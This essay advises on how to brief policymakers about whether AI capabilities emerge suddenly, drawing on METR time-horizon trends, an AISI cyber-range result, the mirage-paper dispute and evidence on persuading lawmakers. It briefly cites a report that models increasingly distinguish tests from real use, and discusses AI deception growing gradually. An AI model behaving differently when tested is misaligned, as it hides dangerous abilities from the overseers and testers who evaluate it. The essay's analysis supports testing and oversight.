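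Even a steady trend can change speed. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the horizon's doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. At 210 days, the horizon grows a little over threefold in a year. If it instead grew tenfold, a forecast based on the old rate would be too low by a factor of three. Greenblatt had thought a big increase in reinforcement learning might bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. Progress did speed up, but without a very large jump.

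*METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's figures, linked the faster growth to spending on reinforcement learning and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The November figures show no slowdown yet. AI's contribution to research may speed up growth further. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (range 1.3 to 3 times). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can hardly check the estimate.

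In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of about 40. By March, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast already looked much too low. The 95% confidence interval for the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because few tasks were long enough to challenge the newest models. METR's January 2026 update had only 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more.

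In November, Kinniment and colleagues estimated that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. That is close to Cotra's original 24 hours, but the match is less impressive because the tasks changed. If the horizon had doubled every 3.6 months from 12 hours in March, it would have reached about 60 hours by November.

Forecasts of time horizons also don't predict what models will do at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolated horizons with company data on real research tasks. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Progress is fastest where a computer can check the answer, which is also where reinforcement learning works best. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs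 useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### A network that went from unbeaten to always beaten

On 1 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a result that looks very different. Its hardest cyber test, Zero Energy, simulates a company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while the two newer models succeeded in every completed run. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the number of completed runs as 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

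AISI ran the tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off and nobody defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. The results therefore do not show what a member of the public could do with these models, or how well the models would perform against an alert security team.

The change was sudden in calendar time. The test had taken five months to build, and the new models beat it the first time AISI tried them on it. Henry de Zoete, who runs the institute, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". The people best placed to judge were surprised, but their expectation was not a forecast with a stated error, and a better method might have been more accurate.

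The headline result counts only complete successes, so we can't tell from it whether the underlying skill also jumped. Suppose an attack takes 20 independent steps. A model that completes each step 86% of the time would finish about 5% of its attempts, and one that completes each step 99.5% of the time would finish about 90%. A change from complete failure to near-certain success could therefore come from steadier improvement at each step. That improvement would still be large, with the failure rate per step falling from 14% to 0.5%, so the scoring could have exaggerated the change but not created it.

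The result cannot show a jump with scale either, because it compares three products from one company, with no closely spaced models in between, and the products may differ in training method as well as size. It is also compatible with METR's steady trend, which averages over many tasks.

Time and cost still show progress after the pass rate reaches its ceiling. The median successful run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra needed 15.4 hours and $168. Before the first success, progress can be measured by how far a model gets through the network. Those scores for GPT-5.6 Sol and its predecessors would show whether AISI could have predicted the result.

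## Choosing what to tell a policymaker

The Zero Energy result is about the best example an adviser could use to show that AI capabilities emerge suddenly. But a minister may remember only one sentence from a meeting and repeat it to people who know the research, so the adviser has to decide whether that sentence should include the word "suddenly".

### The case for stressing suddenness

Good tests take a long time to build. CSET describes a RAND Corporation trial in which groups of researchers, some with access to a language model, spent hundreds of hours devising and scoring plans for biological attacks. The model didn't seem to help. But it took almost a year after GPT-4's release to design and run such trials, so if the model had helped, the public would have had access to it for most of that time. The next model may have a capability that today's lacks, and a government that waits for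 signs of it before building a test will probably finish too late.

Expert forecasts cannot safely replace tests. CSET reports that in forecasting contests run by Steinhardt, researchers in 2021 greatly underestimated how well models would do on certain tasks by 2022. Their forecasts for 2023 were much more accurate, but nobody could have known beforehand which year's forecasts to trust.

Wrongly expecting gradual progress is also more harmful than wrongly expecting a sudden jump. Early testing wastes some money and staff time if a dangerous ability develops slowly, but if the ability appears between one model release and the next, a government without tests may first learn of it from an attack.

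Finally, the word "suddenly" gives policymakers a reason to doubt that companies will stop their own dangerous AI. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025), who briefs parliamentarians for the campaign group ControlAI, recalls a British parliamentarian who said that if a company's AI posed unacceptable risks, its board would stop it. But a board can stop only what it knows about, and it may not know about a capability that emerged suddenly. García Martínez adds that lawmakers need points they can remember and explain to others. "Capabilities emerge suddenly" is easier to remember than a statement about forecasting error.

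### The case against

The claim is also easy to rebut. The mirage paper won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and an aide who looks up "emergent abilities" will soon find it. A lawmaker who has repeated the claim in public faces a correction, as Senator Murphy did over ChatGPT and chemistry.

Stressing that abilities emerge suddenly can also weaken the case for testing. If dangerous abilities appear without warning, a policymaker may reasonably ask why the government should pay to measure them. The mirage paper gives a better reason to measure, since it shows that some abilities improve visibly before the headline score rises.

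Telling policymakers that capabilities emerge suddenly also doesn't tell them what harm to prevent. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who had once called himself "freaked out" by advanced AI, told Politico that fear of frontier models was not enough to legislate on, and that he wanted to know "what is the threat or the harm that we're trying to stop" (*In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*).

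The case against telling policymakers that capabilities emerge suddenly is stronger. The practical argument for early testing holds as long as nobody can confidently rule out a dangerous ability in the next model, whether or not capabilities jump sharply. An adviser can make that argument without saying "suddenly", though the sentence will be less memorable.

### How "debunked" reached NIST

On 14 December 2023, six leaders of the House Science Committee wrote to the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency setting up an AI Safety Institute. They were three Republicans and three Democrats, including the committee's chairman, Frank Lucas, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research*, 2023). The institute was six weeks old and planned to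 fund outside research. The members wanted the money to go to sound science, and complained that findings in AI safety were "often self-referential" and that researchers disagreed about basic definitions.

Their example was "emergent capabilities", a claim they said had been "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis", citing the mirage paper. Advocates had used this claim to win support for AI safety, and it had become a reason to doubt the field's research.

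The members made two errors. They aimed the mirage paper at *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2023 study in which Microsoft researchers tried an early version of GPT-4 on a wide range of problems. Schaeffer and colleagues had not tested GPT-4. Their argument concerns the shape of a curve drawn through models of different sizes, whereas the Microsoft researchers were mainly describing what one model could do. Someone could criticise their study on other grounds, but the mirage paper does not refute it. (CSET's summary of the letter has the members debunking Wei and colleagues' paper, which would at least have been the right target.)

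The members also ignored Schaeffer and colleagues' plain statement that their paper did not show emergent abilities to be impossible. The paper explained some of the reported jumps, which is much less than "debunked" implies.

The complaint about definitions was fair, because "emergent" has many meanings. The members also noted that new evaluation suites could take years to develop and concluded that NIST should not rush, though an advocate could use the same fact to argue for starting early.

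A lawmaker who says "debunked" may still support testing. FedScoop reports that Jay Obernolte, one of the Republicans who signed the letter, now sponsors a bipartisan bill to write the AI Safety Institute's successor into law.

### "We should be able to see it coming"

Supporters of the mirage paper have overstated it too. On 8 May 2023, ten days after the preprint appeared, Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, published a press article about it. The article quotes Schaeffer as saying that if artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can match people across most intellectual work) emerges, "we should be able to see it coming." It also tells readers they need not worry about stumbling onto AGI.

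That claim goes well beyond what rescoring arithmetic tests can show. To see a capability coming, somebody has to choose the right smooth measure in advance, apply it to each new model, extrapolate correctly and warn people who can act. Schaeffer and Koyejo later co-wrote a paper on why benchmark scores had remained so hard to predict. Schaeffer may have meant only that foresight is possible in principle, but a policymaker will probably think he is promising it.

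Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and teacher, drew a similar conclusion from the paper in a letter to readers, *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI's Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional*. He expects AI's ability to deceive to grow gradually, as a child's does, leaving "plenty of time to spot issues in advance". His example is his five-year-old daughter, who recruited her three-year-old brother to mislead him at hide-and-seek but whispered the plan loudly enough for him to hear all of it.

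Gradual improvement can still be fast, and people outside a laboratory may not see it. Ng's own example is AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol after years of steady progress in computer Go. The win still surprised the public, and legislators usually know no more than the public about what a laboratory is building. Deception may be especially hard to spot. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), warns that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected.

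Ng's confidence depends on developers continuing to monitor their systems and to do red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. People who cite the letter should include this condition. With it, the letter supports paying for tests.

### The wording of the 2026 safety report

The same *International AI Safety Report* gives advisers more careful wording, which people on either side of the mirage dispute could accept. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. Bengio and colleagues write that specific capabilities "can emerge unpredictably even as overall performance improves steadily", without specifying how often this happens. They add that researchers disagree about how unpredictable the leaps are, and cannot yet tell whether new methods will make them easier to forecast.

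The example Bengio and colleagues give is less helpful. Models became sharply better at adding large numbers once testers prompted them to work step by step, so the jump came from a change of prompt rather than from gradual growth in model size. This shows that a trained model may have an ability nobody has yet found, which is a good reason to retest existing models when new techniques appear. It does not show that making a model larger produces a jump, though a hurried reader could think so because the paper goes on to discuss "sudden jumps" in general.

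The report's figures also need dates. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that the length of software tasks AI can complete was doubling about every seven months. METR's November estimate of the doubling time was 3.6 months.

### What is known about persuading lawmakers

A search found no experiments on telling policymakers that AI capabilities emerge suddenly. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes the closest experiment found. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with a think tank to send about 7,300 US state legislators one of six emails, chosen at random. Emails that told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition, drew 30% more engagement than emails with only basic information about the think tank. Emails with expert information did about as well as those with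 stories. Engagement meant clicking a link, or registering for or attending a webinar, so the experiment measured attention rather than belief. The result suggests that a concrete case is a reasonable way to open a briefing.

Other studies used material too broad to isolate the effect of one claim. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) included a "Doomsday" packet of articles about severe, large-scale risks to test whether a single reading session could shift opinion. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), researchers randomly assigned AI experts one of four passages that differed in author, subject and tone. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports surveys of a Harvard audience before and after a book talk, which cannot separate the effect of one argument from that of the rest of the event.

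Advocates have described their own experience in more detail, but they are campaigners and met only the lawmakers and staff who agreed to see them. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez advises briefers to say how certain they are of each claim, because lawmakers hear confident people all day. Some lawmakers did accept strong wording. Staffers had predicted that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction", but about a third of the lawmakers in the earlier set of briefings backed it.

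Part of that success may have come from citing people with authority. García Martínez found that people responded to "AI poses an extinction risk" with "How so?", but wanted to hear more when shown a list of the Nobel laureates and company heads who had signed a similar warning. For sudden capabilities, a comparable authority is the *International AI Safety Report*, which describes a disagreement. An adviser who presents the report as more certain than that can no longer rely on its authority.

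Advocates also disagree about whether to open with alarming claims. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites a survey of over 10,000 people in five countries in which concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, even as messages about extinction increased. This trend alone cannot show whether the messages caused the fall.

### Choosing the words

The adviser should first decide which claim to make in the briefing: that performance jumps with scale, that nobody could have forecast the jump, that nobody trained for the ability, or that nobody noticed the ability. For most decisions about testing, the useful claims are that forecasts are unreliable and that abilities can go unnoticed. The claim about training is the easiest to garble. CSET gives the example of a *60 Minutes* voiceover that said some AI systems were "teaching themselves skills". Self-teaching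 was never part of the scientific definition of emergence.

The wording should then be no stronger than the evidence. Here is an overstated version:

> "AI models suddenly and unpredictably acquire dangerous capabilities as they get bigger."

This treats a disputed pattern as a general rule, and it extends findings about arithmetic and exam questions to dangerous abilities without saying so. It also implies that size is what matters, when developers now get much of their progress from better methods. An understated version makes the opposite mistake:

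> "Sudden jumps are a measurement error, so we will see dangerous capabilities coming."

Some jumps survive a change of metric, and a smooth curve is not yet a forecast. A defensible version would be:

> "Developers cannot yet reliably predict when a model will gain a particular capability, so if today's model fails a test, the next one may still pass it."

The sentence leaves out how sharp the change will be, because the decision to test again doesn't depend on it.

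Next, the adviser should connect the claim to something the listener can do. One parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, Orpheus and hath discuss the 50 to 70 meetings Orpheus held with congressional staff in May and June 2023. Many staffers asked for draft legislation. Orpheus came to regret a policy paper of more than 20 pages and started bringing a one-page summary. The request has to change with the listener, because a minister might be able to fund a testing team, while a backbencher might only be able to put a question to a minister.

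It also helps to have a reply ready for "Wasn't that debunked?" For example:

> "The claim that AI capabilities emerge suddenly is partly right. A 2023 paper showed that all-or-nothing scoring explains some of the reported jumps. It did not rule out real ones, and later experiments found jumps that better scoring did not remove. We still can't reliably forecast specific abilities, so we want regular tests."

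An adviser who starts with "partly" acknowledges what the critics got right. Flatly denying the criticism would make the adviser look uninformed to anyone who has read the paper.

### A sample briefing

The following takes about a minute to read aloud:

> AI developers can partly predict how much a new model will improve overall, but they can't reliably predict which tasks it will master or when. In 2026, one OpenAI model failed every attempt at the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated cyberattack. Two newer ones succeeded in every completed run, with safeguards off and nobody defending the network. Scientists disagree about how often abilities appear abruptly, and scoring methods explain some reported jumps. Early testing makes sense either way, because building a good test can take many months. We ask you to fund independent testing of the most capable models before release and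 after major updates. We also ask you to require developers to report how far each model gets through a dangerous task, not only whether it finishes.

The cyber example gives the adviser a concrete case and a threat to point to. The adviser should be ready to add that a setup error gave the models extra initial access, and that the result does not show a jump in capability with scale.

### Which requests depend on the dispute

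Some policy requests make sense whether abilities improve smoothly or appear abruptly, and others need one side to be right. The table gives the reasoning for six common ones:

| Request | If abilities improve smoothly | If some appear abruptly |
|---|---|---|
| Test each major model before release and after big updates | Each test adds a point to the trend | Tests can catch a new ability before the public gets it |
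| Report partial progress on dangerous tasks | Shows how close a model is to success | Gives warning only in some cases, but costs little |
| Require safeguards at a margin below the danger threshold | Gives time to prepare | Helps unless one release jumps the whole margin |
| Skip tests while the trend looks safe | Reasonable if forecasts are good | Could miss a dangerous ability |
| Pause training because the next model might jump | Hard to justify on this ground | Easier to justify |
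| Treat a fixed amount of training compute as the line between safe and dangerous | Works only while training methods stay much the same | Nobody knows where to put the line |

Repeated testing is worthwhile whichever view is right, but passing a test should not count as proof of safety. CSET points out that evaluations can generally show that a capability is present, but not that it is absent. Testers may not have found the right prompt. Developers could share detailed results on partial progress with a regulator in confidence, since publishing them might help an attacker see which steps remain.

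A safety margin makes sense on either view, but its proper size depends on which view is right. Suppose a regulator considers a model dangerous once it completes a 20-step attack half the time, and requires safeguards at a 10% success rate. If the steps are independent, the failure rate per step has to fall from about 11% to 3.4% for the model to go from 10% to 50%. If that rate halves every six months, the margin gives the regulator about ten months. Requiring safeguards at a 1% success rate would give almost sixteen. If one release can take a model from 1% to 50%, neither margin leaves any time to act between releases, and only a test before release will help.

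Compute thresholds work badly as a measure of danger, but they are more defensible as a way to decide which developers must run tests. Bengio and colleagues calculate that, if algorithms improve at the upper end of current estimates, models could match a given capability with 10 to 100 times less compute by 2030. A regulator that relied on a fixed threshold would miss those models even if every ability improved smoothly.

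A pause may have other justifications. García Martínez and ControlAI seek a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, because they believe nobody can develop it safely or keep it under control. Smooth progress would not refute that argument, and an advocate who wants a pause for that reason should say so instead of relying on claims of sudden jumps.
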